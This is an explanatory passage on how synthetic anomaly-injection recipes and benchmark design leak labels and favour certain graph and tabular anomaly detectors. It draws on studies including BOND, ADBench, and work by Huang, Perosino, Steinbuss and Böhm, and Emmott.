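The recipe makes two kinds of anomaly. A structural outlier has suspicious links, like an account in a fraud ring where all the accounts deal with one another. A contextual outlier has attributes that differ from those of its neighbours. Huang and colleagues give the example of a football player whose contacts are all music teachers.

Cora, a graph of about 2,700 machine-learning papers, is the usual test case. The injection goes as follows:

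1. Pick 15 normal nodes at random and link each of them to all the others. A fully connected group like this is called a clique. Cora gets five cliques, so 75 papers become structural outliers.
2. Pick another 75 normal nodes to become contextual outliers.
3. For each of these, draw 50 random nodes as candidates and compute the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between its attribute vector and each candidate's.
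4. Overwrite the node's attributes with a copy of the most distant candidate's. Its links stay as they were.

Each edit has a sensible reason behind it. Fifteen unrelated papers that all cite one another would be odd, and choosing the most distant of 50 candidates makes the new attributes very different from the old ones.

### How the edits leak the labels

The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours. Joining a clique adds 14 more, for a total of roughly 18. A detector can therefore find a clique member by counting its neighbours (its degree) without checking whether they are related to one another.

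In *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba (2026) found that degree alone separated clique members from normal nodes with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on Cora, 0.99 on Citeseer (another citation graph) and 0.94 on PubMed (medical papers).

The leak in the attributes is less obvious. Let t be the attribute vector of the node to be changed and s that of a candidate. Write |s| for the norm of s, which is its length, and α for the angle between the two vectors. The squared distance between them is

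|s − t|² = |s|² − 2|s||t| cos α + |t|²

The last term is the same for all 50 candidates. The middle term is large only if the candidate resembles the node. The first term grows with the square of the candidate's length, which means that long vectors tend to be chosen whatever they contain.

Suppose each paper's vector has a 1 for every dictionary word the paper uses and a 0 for every other word. The norm is then the square root of the number of words used. The paper to be changed uses 9 words, so |t| = 3. Candidate A also uses 9 words but shares none with the paper, so its squared distance is 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. Candidate B uses 25 words, so |s| = 5, and shares 3 with the paper, so cos α = 3/(5 × 3) = 0.2. Its squared distance is 25 − 6 + 9 = 28. The recipe picks B because its distance is larger, even though A has no words in common with the paper.

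Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that a vector's length is independent of its direction. For a fixed angle α between a candidate s and t, the squared distance between them falls until |s| reaches |t| cos α, then rises. That turning point is never above |t|, and a random candidate is longer than t half the time, so more than half of all candidates are in the range where a longer vector is farther from t.

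Choosing among 50 candidates magnifies the bias implied by "more than half". If the vectors had so little in common that the middle term could be ignored, the selected node would be the one with the longest vector among 50 random nodes. Its vector would be longer than a random normal node's with probability 50/51, which is a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Huang and colleagues measured nearly 0.98 on all four of their datasets when they used the norm alone as the anomaly score.

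They also tried to fix the recipe. Using fewer candidates reduced the leak. Using cosine distance, which ignores length and would have picked candidate A, eliminated it on some datasets but not all.

### Two numbers against five deep detectors

Huang and colleagues then built a trivial baseline called DegNorm. It standardizes each node's degree and norm, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the two. It doesn't learn which nodes belong together. The table compares its ROC-AUC with those of five deep detectors on four injected datasets, including one from the social network Flickr.

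| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegNorm | 0.893 | 0.939 | 0.907 | 0.752 |
| CoLA | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.921 | 0.753 |
| DONE | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.766 | 0.748 |
| AnomalyDAE | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.890 | 0.752 |
| DOMINANT | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.744 |
| CONAD | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.693 | 0.740 |

DegNorm beat all five on Cora and Citeseer. On PubMed it was 0.014 behind the best, and on Flickr the gap was under 0.002.

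The authors had a stake in this result, because the paper also proposes their own detector, VGOD, which scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on these datasets. But they gave the competing detectors an advantage by stopping each one's training when its ROC-AUC peaked, which requires the labels. Poor training therefore probably doesn't explain why those detectors scored below DegNorm.

The Flickr results suggest that the deep detectors relied on the leaks. A high score for DegNorm does not prove this on its own, because the deep detectors might have found the same nodes in a better way. The average Flickr user has about 63 neighbours, so 14 more hardly stand out, and none of the five deep detectors scored above 0.62 on clique members there. On the three citation graphs, where clique members do stand out by their degree, CoLA scored at least 0.94 on them, and AnomalyDAE and DONE at least 0.83. Cliques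 are also harder to detect in a dense graph for other reasons, but VGOD still scored 0.84 on Flickr by checking how much a node's neighbours differ from one another.

Huang and colleagues also designed structural outliers without the leak, by replacing a node's neighbours with random nodes from other topics, which leaves its degree unchanged. On the citation graphs, all four rival detectors tested on both kinds of outlier did worse on these than on a mix of cliques of different sizes. AnomalyDAE fell from 0.90 to 0.57 on PubMed, and DOMINANT from 0.92 to 0.84 on Cora. But on Flickr, DOMINANT rose from 0.57 to 0.92, probably because replacing some 63 neighbours is a far bigger change than adding a few. The new method thus changes the severity of the anomaly as well as removing the leak. It also suits VGOD, which looks for mixed neighbours.

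### Is a high degree a fair clue?

A defender of the recipe could say that degree is a legitimate signal. Fraud gangs and networks of automated accounts do form dense groups, and a detector that flags them for their many links is working as intended.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a famous person, who has many friends but is not an outlier if they all belong to the same circle. Perosino and colleagues offer stronger evidence from scoring the nodes of eight graphs with organic anomalies by degree alone. The average AUPRC was 0.10, and random scores would have averaged 0.09. On Cora and Citeseer with injected anomalies, degree scored 0.23 and 0.24, where random scores would have got about 0.03. Degree helped somewhat on a few of the organic graphs, such as Tolokers, a network of crowd workers, where it scored 0.28 against 0.22 for random scores. But its advantage over random scores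 on organic graphs was never close to its advantage on the graphs with injected anomalies.

### BOND's injected and organic graphs

The BOND benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests the same 14 detectors on three datasets with injected anomalies and six with real ones. Three of the detectors ignore the graph's links, three are classical graph methods, and eight are deep graph methods.

Liu and colleagues had changed the injection recipe to make the outliers harder to spot. They made each group about twice as large as the average degree, or 10 nodes on Cora, and dropped each link within a group with a probability of 20%. A group member on Cora therefore gains about seven links rather than 14. The team also matched the number of candidates for the attribute swap to the group size.

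The table gives the average ROC-AUC over 20 runs with randomly chosen settings. A dash means that the method ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Outliers | DOMINANT | AnomalyDAE | Radar | Isolation forest | Best of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (injected) | 138 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Amazon (injected) | 694 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Flickr (injected) | 4,414 | 0.78 | 0.66 | – | 0.57 | 0.85 |
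| Weibo (organic) | 868 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Reddit (organic) | 366 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Disney (organic) | 6 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Books (organic) | 28 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Enron (organic) | 5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| DGraph (organic) | 15,509 | – | – | – | 0.61 | 0.61 |

DOMINANT scores well above Radar on Cora but only 0.56 on Reddit, barely better than guessing. The local outlier factor, which ignores the links, has the best score on Reddit. Radar reaches 0.99 on Weibo. On DGraph, a network of 3.7 million accounts at a lending company, ten of the 14 methods ran out of memory or time, and three of the four that finished scored below 0.5.

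Disney and Enron have too few anomalies to provide strong evidence. Disney has six, so the ROC-AUC of a detector that scores at random has a standard deviation of about 0.12 there. All 14 averages on Disney are within 0.12 of 0.5, so they are not evidence that any of the methods differs from chance. The evidence for a real gap comes mainly from Reddit, which has hundreds of labelled outliers, and DGraph, which has thousands.

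### What the detectors pick up

The scores for each kind of injected outlier help explain the gap. On all three injected datasets, a plain autoencoder that does not use the links had the best average score on contextual outliers (0.89 on Cora, 0.94 on Flickr and 0.99 on Amazon), although a graph version of it tied on two of them. A contextual outlier is by definition a node that does not match its neighbours, so a detector should need to look at the neighbours to find it. On structural outliers, the same plain autoencoder scored at chance level.

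The number of candidates predicts these scores quite well. If the swap always picked the most extreme of q candidates on some fixed scale, a detector that ranked nodes on that scale would have a ROC-AUC of q/(q + 1). Liu and colleagues used 10 candidates on Cora, 20 on Flickr and 70 on Amazon, which gives 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99. This suggests that the autoencoder mostly detects the extreme attribute vectors that the swap selects, regardless of their context.

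Autoencoders can benefit from both leaks because a long attribute vector or a long list of links gives them more to get wrong, which raises the reconstruction error. DOMINANT, which reconstructs both the links and the attributes, scored at least 0.93 on structural outliers on all three datasets. A similar autoencoder that reconstructs only the attributes scored about 0.5.

Organic labels have no such connection to degree or norm. The outliers are banned users in Reddit, borrowers with overdue loans in DGraph, e-mail addresses that sent spam in Enron, and, in Disney, films that high-school students picked by majority vote. Liu and colleagues found that the outliers in Reddit and DGraph differ little from normal nodes in how dense their surroundings are or how dissimilar their neighbours are.

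These datasets do contain some usable signal. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, had reached a ROC-AUC of 0.75 on Reddit and 0.79 on DGraph, while the best single runs in BOND reached 0.60 and 0.62. So the attributes and links hold information about who gets banned or falls behind on a loan, but these people are not unusual in the way the detectors measure. Better injection would not help a detector that has no labels from which to learn that information.

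### The Weibo exception

Weibo is the one large organic dataset on which most graph detectors succeed. Its nodes are users of a Chinese social network, and 868 of the 8,405 count as suspicious. These users happen to fit both of the recipe's definitions of an anomaly. Their neighbours are linked to each other more often than normal users' neighbours are (a clustering coefficient of 0.40 against 0.30). Their attributes are also much less like their neighbours' attributes, with an average similarity of 0.004 against 0.99 for normal users.

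With a difference that large, even a simple detector can score well. DegNorm scored 0.89 on Weibo in Huang and colleagues' tests, and the norm alone scored 0.93 in Perosino and colleagues' tests. The labels came from the timing of users' activity, and the attributes contain no timestamps, so the large norms seem to be a real property of these users rather than a label leak. But a high score on Weibo is weak evidence that a detector will find other real anomalies.

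A high ROC-AUC can hide a poor result. DOMINANT's ROC-AUC on Weibo was 0.85, but its AUPRC was only 0.18, where random scores would get 0.10. Radar's AUPRC was 0.92.

### Later unsupervised detectors

The pattern was still there three years later. *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 existing methods with a new one on four injected and six organic datasets. One of the 14 used only a node's degree, and it beat most of the others on the injected data. Hypersphere methods train a network to place normal nodes close to a central point, then score each node by its distance from that point. Autoencoders generally did better than these methods on the injected data and worse on the organic data.

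Ni and colleagues' own detector, a hypersphere method, scored at least 0.99 on all four injected datasets. On the organic ones it scored 0.63 on Questions (a question-and-answer site), 0.65 on Reddit, 0.77 on Books and Enron, 0.85 on Disney and 0.98 on Weibo. Of the five organic datasets that the two studies share, it beat the BOND averages on Reddit, Books and Disney, but Radar had done better on Weibo and Enron. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, though, because Ni and colleagues chose settings for each dataset and used labelled validation data to decide when to stop training. They also tested on only 30% of the nodes, which leaves about two anomalies in the Disney test set.

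The AUPRC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on the injected datasets but only 0.05 on both Reddit and Questions, where random scores would get 0.03.

Injected data also influenced the design of this detector. One component gives more weight to links with high curvature, which is large when the two ends of a link share neighbours. To justify it, Ni and colleagues plotted the curvature of links in Citeseer and found that it was mostly positive between two anomalies and mostly negative between an anomaly and a normal node. But the anomalies in Citeseer are injected, and any two members of a clique share 13 neighbours by construction. A similar plot for Weibo supports the idea on organic data, but Weibo is the organic dataset that most resembles the injection recipe.

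### A gain that depended on the recipe

All the detectors discussed so far work without labels. Perosino and colleagues, who promote no method of their own, asked whether injected data can also mislead researchers who have a few labels. They gave each detector 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes, on eight organic and nine injected datasets, and repeated each test with ten different choices of labelled nodes.

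The study examined oversampling, a common remedy when one class is rare, which adds artificial examples of that class to the training data. The variant that did best, ROSE, copies labelled anomalies and adds random noise to the copies until there are 80 of them. The study compared oversampling mostly with class weighting, which makes each real anomaly count for more.

The ten detector set-ups belong to three families. The first is graph neural networks, which describe each node by combining its attributes with those of its neighbours. The second is tree ensembles (random forests and XGBoost), which combine many decision trees and work on a table of each node's attributes and the averages of its neighbours' attributes. The third is two versions of TabPFN, a network pre-trained to make predictions from small tables. The table shows how much ROSE changed AUPRC, in points of 0.01. An asterisk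 marks a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero, which the authors call "resolved".

| Detector | Organic (8 datasets) | Injected (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, default settings | +0.94 | +5.22* |
| Random forest, default settings | +0.99 | +4.40* |
| XGBoost, tuned | +0.91 | +2.57* |
| Random forest, tuned | −0.52 | +1.64 |
| TabPFN on the same table | −0.25 | +2.52* |
| TabPFN on a richer table (TFM4GAD) | −0.63 | +0.25 |
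| Four graph neural networks | −0.95 to −0.17 | −0.25 to +0.67 |

A researcher who had tested default XGBoost only on the injected datasets would have reported a clear improvement. On the organic datasets, neither ROSE nor any of the other five oversampling methods produced an average gain distinguishable from zero with any detector. The true gain may not be zero, but for eight of the ten set-ups, all except the two default tree ensembles, the interval for ROSE rules out an average gain of more than two points. Scores rose on some datasets and fell on others, and the choice of labelled nodes affected the score more than the choice of method.

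The gain on injected anomalies came mainly from the attribute swaps. ROSE had a resolved gain of 2.6 to 10.8 points on these swaps with all six tree and TabPFN set-ups, but no resolved gain on cliques.

The norm leak was an obvious possible cause. Used as an anomaly score without training, the norm had an average AUPRC of 0.41 on the swaps, while the default tree ensembles reached only 0.12 to 0.16 even with ROSE. Across all anomalies in the nine injected datasets, the norm averaged 0.26 and the best graph neural network 0.23. On the organic datasets, the same network averaged 0.38 and the norm 0.17, with most of the norm's score coming from Weibo.

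### Removing the leak

Perosino and colleagues tested the suspicion by injecting anomalies into nine graphs and varying the number of candidates for each swap, while keeping the cliques and the swapped nodes the same. The table gives AUPRC in points, and random scores would get about 2.4.

| Candidates per swap | Norm alone, as a multiple of chance | XGBoost | Gain from ROSE | Random forest | Gain from ROSE | BWGNN (graph neural network) |
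|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.1 | +0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | +0.6 | 4.4 | +0.9 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 6.1 | +2.5 | 6.2 | +4.8 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 11.4 | +6.6 | 12.6 | +10.4 | 30.8 |

The gain from ROSE grows in step with the leak. With a single candidate, where the norm gives nothing away, there is no gain.

In a second test, they kept 50 candidates but drew them from the nodes whose norms were closest to that of the node to be changed. The most distant candidate still differed in content but had almost the same norm. On three graphs whose attributes are word counts or similar lists, the gain fell from 19.8 points to zero for the random forest and from 11.6 to 0.1 for XGBoost. Across these graphs and six others, they no longer detected any gain.

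Both tests have a serious limit, which is acknowledged in the paper. Without the leak, the detectors could hardly find the swapped nodes. On the three word-based graphs, every detector fell to about the level of chance, including BWGNN, which had scored 56 points under the standard recipe. Oversampling cannot improve the detection of nodes that are undetectable, so its gain might have vanished for that reason alone, and the tests cannot separate the two explanations.

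The Reddit graph partly avoids this problem. TabPFN scored about 20 points on swaps injected there under both recipes, although the norm was almost useless, so these swaps were detectable without the leak. ROSE lowered the score by 8 points under the standard recipe and by 15 under the other. This fits the idea that ROSE's gain needs the leak, but the evidence comes from one detector on one graph.

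In the single-candidate row, each altered node takes the attributes of a random other node. It is still a contextual outlier in the intended sense, unless the donor happens to resemble it. Yet the detectors did hardly better than chance on such nodes, even after seeing about ten labelled examples. Most of what they could detect in the standard swaps therefore came from the swap procedure's choice of the most distant of many candidates.

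However, a leak is not enough to produce a gain. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the norm detected the swaps at 14 to 25 times chance, but ROSE did not improve their detection. Perosino and colleagues also do not know why noise helps where it does. Copying the anomalies without noise brought no improvement, while adding a tenth of the usual noise brought most of the gain. Giving XGBoost the degree and the norm as extra columns raised its score on the injected datasets by 8.1 points, more than ROSE had. This is consistent with ROSE partly making up for information that XGBoost was not using, but the random forest gained only 0.6 points from the same columns.

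The contrast between organic and injected datasets is also confounded because the two groups use different graphs. To check this, the researchers used the standard recipe to inject anomalies into five of the organic graphs, then compared the gain from ROSE on each graph's injected and organic anomalies. For XGBoost, the two gains differed by 0.6 points, too little to resolve. For the random forest, ROSE did 6.0 points worse on the injected anomalies because of losses on cliques. Perosino and colleagues therefore do not attribute the contrast to injection itself. Only the gain on attribute swaps persisted on these graphs, at 3.0 points for XGBoost and 5.2 for the random forest.

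Some of the original gain also came from weak baselines. Ordinary tuning added about three points to each tree ensemble across all 17 datasets, as much as ROSE did. After tuning, the average gain from ROSE fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for XGBoost and from 2.8 to 0.6 for the random forest. The researchers had specified only the first comparison, with default tree ensembles, before they saw any test results. That comparison showed both the gain on injected data and the lack of one on organic data. They added the experiments on the leak afterwards and computed several hundred intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the steady rise in the table is better evidence than any single interval.

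## Does a benchmark favour detectors that share its generator's assumptions?

A synthetic benchmark can favour a detector even without label leaks like those in the graph datasets. Whoever writes the generator has to decide what "unusual" means, such as being far from all other items or breaking the usual relation between two features, and a detector built on the same idea has an advantage. The evidence is clearest for tabular data, where researchers have defined several kinds of anomaly precisely and run the same detectors on each.

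### A ring and a tight group

The quantile rule by Röchner and colleagues misses an anomaly in the middle of a ring because it scores an item by its share of extreme features, and a central point has none. Suppose 100 normal points lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 10 around the origin, and one anomaly lies at the centre. The cut-offs on each axis are near −9.8 and 9.8, so the anomaly, which has the value 0 on both axes, scores 0. Twenty of the normal points, at the far left, right, top and bottom of the ring, are extreme on one axis and score 0.5. If ties count as half, the rule's ROC-AUC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

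The k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) easily finds the anomaly. With k = 5, it scores each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The anomaly scores 10, the distance from the centre to the ring, while a point on the ring scores only 1.9.

In another version of the dataset, six anomalies almost on top of each other at (30, 30) replace the central anomaly, and both detectors train on all 106 points without labels. The quantile rule gives all six the highest possible score because they are extreme on both axes. But kNN scores each anomaly close to zero, because its five nearest neighbours are the other five anomalies, and so ranks every normal point as more anomalous.

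| Detector | ROC-AUC, one anomaly at the centre | ROC-AUC, six anomalies at (30, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile rule | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| kNN, k = 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A designer could therefore make either detector look perfect and the other useless. The settings also matter, because kNN with k = 10 would find all six.

### Four kinds of anomaly in ADBench

Han and colleagues ran 98,436 experiments for ADBench, with 14 unsupervised, seven semi-supervised and nine supervised algorithms. They tested the algorithms on the 57 unmodified datasets, and also replaced the original anomalies with generated ones of four known types.

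| Type | What is unusual | How the team generated it | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The item lies just outside its own cluster | Fit a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, then draw from it with the covariance multiplied by 5 | Local outlier factor (LOF) |
| Global | The item is far from most of the data | Draw each feature evenly from a range about 10% wider than the observed one | kNN |
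| Dependency | Each value is ordinary but the combination is not | Keep each feature's own distribution but draw the features independently | kNN, with LOF second |
| Clustered | The anomalies resemble one another | Multiply the cluster centres by 5 and draw from the shifted clusters | One-class SVM |

In a table of children's ages and heights, for example, a three-year-old who is 165 cm tall is a dependency anomaly. The one-class SVM, which performed best on clustered anomalies, draws a boundary around most of the training data.

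LOF's lead on local anomalies and kNN's on global ones were statistically significant, but LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies. A suitable assumption gave a detector a large advantage. On local anomalies, no detector that used labels beat LOF when half or fewer of the anomalies were labelled. Above that level, only XGBOD did, which feeds the scores of several unsupervised detectors into a supervised one. Clustered anomalies were the exception because they resemble one another, so a few labelled examples are enough to learn what the rest look like.

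Some of these results were almost inevitable. LOF is designed to find items that differ from their surroundings, and the generator made the local anomalies differ in that way. The tests show that the detectors work as intended, but not that any of the four types is common in practice.

The result for dependency anomalies was less predictable. Han and colleagues modelled how features normally vary together with a copula, a function that describes the dependence between features separately from the distribution of each one. One of the 14 unsupervised detectors, COPOD, is also based on copulas, yet kNN and LOF outperformed it. Han and colleagues mention in their discussion of running times that COPOD treats each feature independently, which makes it poor at spotting odd combinations of values. kNN doesn't model dependence, but it detects items in empty regions of the data, where odd combinations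 usually fall. So a generator and a detector can use the same mathematics without sharing an assumption about anomalies.

The generator's parameters also determine how hard the task is. Multiplying the covariance by 5 increases the typical distance from a cluster's centre by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. For a single cluster, the best possible detector would then have a ROC-AUC of 0.73 with one feature, 0.83 with two and 0.99 with ten, so the same setting produces much easier anomalies when the data has more features.

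Detectors' results differ just as sharply on the 57 original datasets. On one built from images of letters, kNN had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, LOF 0.84 and the isolation forest 0.61. On a breast-cancer dataset, the isolation forest scored 0.98 and LOF 0.41. On a set of web connections called *http*, the isolation forest was almost perfect and kNN scored 0.03. A score that low means kNN ranked nearly all the anomalies below the normal items, probably because the anomalies form a dense group, like the six points at (30, 30). A separate experiment supports this explanation. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times, the median ROC-AUC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16%, while detectors with labels were almost unaffected.

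### Fitting a generator to real data

Han and colleagues adapted their method from Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, who wanted the normal data to be realistic and the anomalies to have a known character. Adding artificial anomalies to real normal data would not guarantee that character. An anomaly is local only in relation to the cluster around it, and in recorded data the true shape of that cluster is unknown. Their method therefore replaces the normal data as well:

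1. Take a real dataset and keep only the items labelled normal.
2. Fit a statistical model to them, such as a Gaussian mixture or a copula.
3. Change the model in one specific way, for example by enlarging the covariance or removing all dependence between features.
4. Draw normal items from the original model and anomalies from the changed one.

Both models are known exactly, so one can calculate how well an ideal detector would do. Some generated anomalies land among the normal items, and no detector could pick those out.

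Steinbuss and Böhm tested how realistic generated normal data was on 19 datasets. They trained a random forest to separate normal items from anomalies, using 70% of the real data, and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. Then they replaced the normal items in the training data with generated ones and repeated the test. If the generated items are realistic, accuracy should hardly fall. With Gaussian mixtures the median drop was close to zero, and copulas did nearly as well.

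This is good evidence, but it has limits. The test only checks whether the generated items preserve whatever separates normal data from one particular set of anomalies. Steinbuss and Böhm also point out that if the classifier already does badly on a dataset, its accuracy will drop little even when the generated items are poor. And the result applies only to the normal data. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced the anomalies instead. They had expected this because they did not design the generated anomalies to resemble the real ones.

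They then compared four kinds of detector: the isolation forest, LOF, a weighted version of kNN, and kernel density estimation, which scores items by the estimated density around them. They ran LOF and kNN with 5 and with 100 neighbours. The isolation forest and kNN did best on the real anomalies. The order was similar on global anomalies, where LOF with 5 neighbours came last. Choosing local or dependency anomalies in step 3 instead moved LOF with 5 neighbours to first place. On dependency anomalies, the isolation forest and the 100-neighbour versions of LOF and kNN did little better than chance.

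The global anomalies came from a uniform distribution, which was a poor match when Steinbuss and Böhm fitted it to the real anomalies. Every detector had a higher average AUPRC on the global anomalies than on the real ones, but the ranking of detectors was roughly the same. Synthetic anomalies can therefore be useful for ranking detectors even when the scores don't carry over to real data.

Steinbuss and Böhm warn that a comparison may be biased if the data comes from a copula and a detector is based on the same kind of copula. Their remedy is to leave such detectors out, since the bias is predictable. This works only if one can tell which detectors are affected, and COPOD's case suggests that the name of the technique is not a reliable guide.

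### Detectors trained on simulated data

The connection is harder to see for pre-trained detectors, some of which learned to detect anomalies from simulated tables. FoMo-0D, from 2025, was trained only on Gaussian mixtures whose anomalies came from the same clusters with a larger variance. Ding and colleagues generated the Gaussian part of their simulated collection in a very similar way. FoMo-0D won 65% of its head-to-head comparisons by ROC-AUC on the whole simulated collection, but only 51% on the datasets with real anomalies.

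Ding and colleagues also broke down the simulated results by type of data. The table shows average ranks among 14 detectors, where 1 is best. TabPFN-OD uses a pre-trained network to predict each feature of an item and takes the average error as the anomaly score. OutFormer is another pre-trained detector. EGMM fits many Gaussian mixtures to the data and flags items to which they assign low probability. Structural causal models generate each feature from others through a chain of causes.

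| Simulated data | TabPFN-OD | OutFormer | EGMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, anomalies break the dependence | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copula, anomalies have extreme values | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Causal model, anomalies have extra noise | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Causal model, anomalies break causal links | 3.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian mixture, anomalies have a larger spread | 8.4 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

TabPFN-OD is nearly unbeatable on copula data but below average on Gaussian mixtures, where OutFormer usually wins. Ding and colleagues think it does well on copulas and causal models because its network trained on tables with many kinds of dependence. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network on different data. A detector's name can also mislead, since EGMM fits Gaussian mixtures yet has its worst average rank on data drawn from them. The researchers attribute its good results elsewhere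 to most of the simulated anomalies, whatever their origin, lying in regions of low density.

These differences affect the overall ranking. EGMM, OutFormer and TabPFN-OD each won about 60% of their ROC-AUC comparisons on real anomalies and about 80% on simulated ones. DTE-NP had the highest win rate on real anomalies, at 64%, but ranked seventh on simulated ones, at 60%.

DTE-NP also led Ding and colleagues to suspect that ADBench itself favours one type of anomaly. DTE-NP is one of the DTE methods, which estimate how much Gaussian noise would turn a normal item into the one being scored. Ding and colleagues show that it ranks items exactly as average squared distance to the nearest neighbours does. DTE-NP, kNN and FoMo-0D did about equally well on ADBench, and all three suit anomalies that resemble normal items with noise added to every feature. They therefore infer that most of ADBench's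 anomalies are of that kind. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from which detectors did best and not from measurements of the anomalies. If the inference is right, a collection of mostly recorded data can favour certain assumptions as much as a generator does.

### What changes the results most

Emmott and colleagues measured how much a benchmark's design matters when all its items come from recorded data. They took 19 classification and regression datasets and divided each into normal items and candidate anomalies. In datasets with two classes, the smaller class supplied the anomalies. They split regression datasets at the median, and sorted the classes in many-class datasets into two groups that were as hard as possible to tell apart.

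They then drew 25,685 benchmarks from these datasets while varying four properties:

- **Difficulty.** A classifier that had seen the labels estimated how easily each item could be mistaken for a member of the other class.
- **Prevalence.** Anomalies made up between 0.1% and 10% of the items.
- **Clustering.** This compares the variance of the anomalies with that of the normal items.
- **Irrelevant features.** The team added columns of values drawn at random from existing columns, until the average distance between items had grown by up to a factor of two.

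They ran eight detectors on every benchmark and discarded those on which no detector was clearly better than a random ranking. At their strict threshold, this removed 41% of the benchmarks for ROC-AUC and 51% for average precision (AUPRC). They then fitted a regression that predicted the remaining scores from the source dataset, the detector and the four properties. It explained 50% of the variation in ROC-AUC and 64% of the variation in average precision, measured relative to chance. The table shows how many percentage points of explained variation were lost when they left out one factor at a time.

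| Factor left out | ROC-AUC | Average precision relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 24.0 | 11.9 |
| Prevalence | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| Choice of detector | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Difficulty | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant features | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Clustering | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The source dataset and the prevalence both mattered more than the choice of detector, even though the benchmarks are meant to compare detectors. But part of the effect of prevalence on average precision is arithmetical. A perfect detector scores about 1,000 times better than chance when 0.1% of items are anomalies, but only 10 times better when 10% are.

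The small figures for clustering and irrelevant features are averages over all detectors, so they don't show changes in the ranking. The next table gives the average results of four detectors, converted back to ROC-AUC. ABOD scores an item by how much the directions to its neighbours vary, since an outlying item has all its neighbours on one side.

| Detector | No irrelevant features | Many irrelevant features | Tightly clustered anomalies |
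|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ABOD | 0.80 | 0.61 | **0.74** |
| Isolation forest | 0.79 | **0.69** | 0.68 |
| LOF | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

A different detector comes first in each column. Emmott and colleagues recommend the isolation forest for general use because it had the best average over all the benchmarks, but they note that their overall comparison would have looked very different without the irrelevant features. To show how easy it would be to tailor a result, they chose four of the 19 source datasets on which kernel density estimation came first by ROC-AUC and another detector, LODA, came first by average precision.

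As a control, they generated one artificial source dataset, and the best detectors generally did better on it than on the real ones. They concluded that researchers should avoid synthetic data. But the control was very simple, with normal items drawn from a single round cluster in ten dimensions and anomalies spread evenly over a cube from −4 to 4 on each axis. The average squared distance from the centre is 10 for the normal items and 53 for the anomalies, so that distance alone separates them almost perfectly. The result is a fair argument against crude generators, but Steinbuss and Böhm's method produces much more realistic data.

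Emmott and colleagues tried that distance rule on their whole collection. On average, the isolation forest's ROC-AUC was about 11% higher than the rule's. No other detector's was more than about 8% higher, and two did worse. The rule would fail completely on the ring, because the anomaly there lies exactly at the mean.

### Broad collections or groups of similar applications?

The quantile rule came second on ADBench, roughly level with deep methods, as we would expect if most of the benchmark's anomalies stand out on many features at once, which Ding and colleagues suspect. The comparison did not include kNN or the isolation forest, so it doesn't establish that ADBench cannot separate good detectors from poor ones. But it does mean that a high average rank on ADBench is weak evidence that a deep method has learned anything beyond extreme values.

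Röchner and colleagues blame the averaging. A new detector may be much better on one kind of problem and worse on another, and the average over 57 unrelated datasets can hide both facts. They propose comparing detectors within "scenarios", groups of applications with the same technical requirements. Each scenario would specify the type and prevalence of anomalies, the kind and size of the data, the available labels, whether results are needed in real time, and whether false alarms or missed cases are worse. The field of application would not matter in itself, so fraud detection and network security could share a scenario if both involve opponents who hide among normal cases and their data and other requirements match.

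One objection is that this would split the field into small niches. The example properties that Röchner and colleagues list allow 9,720 combinations, but they suggest creating a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and considering merging scenarios in which detectors perform indistinguishably. Niches would also make it easier for researchers to pick one in which their method wins. A large shared collection protects against this, and Emmott and colleagues recommend using as many sources as is reasonable for the same reason. Ding and colleagues add that ADBench's 57 datasets are too few for reliable comparisons within subgroups, and that some are near-duplicates.

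Röchner and colleagues accept that broad collections are useful as a common reference, and they would let researchers report both kinds of result. But their proposal is hard to apply in practice, because the type of anomaly is often unknown until some have been found. An operator who does not know whether the next fault will be local or clustered cannot use anomaly type to choose a scenario.

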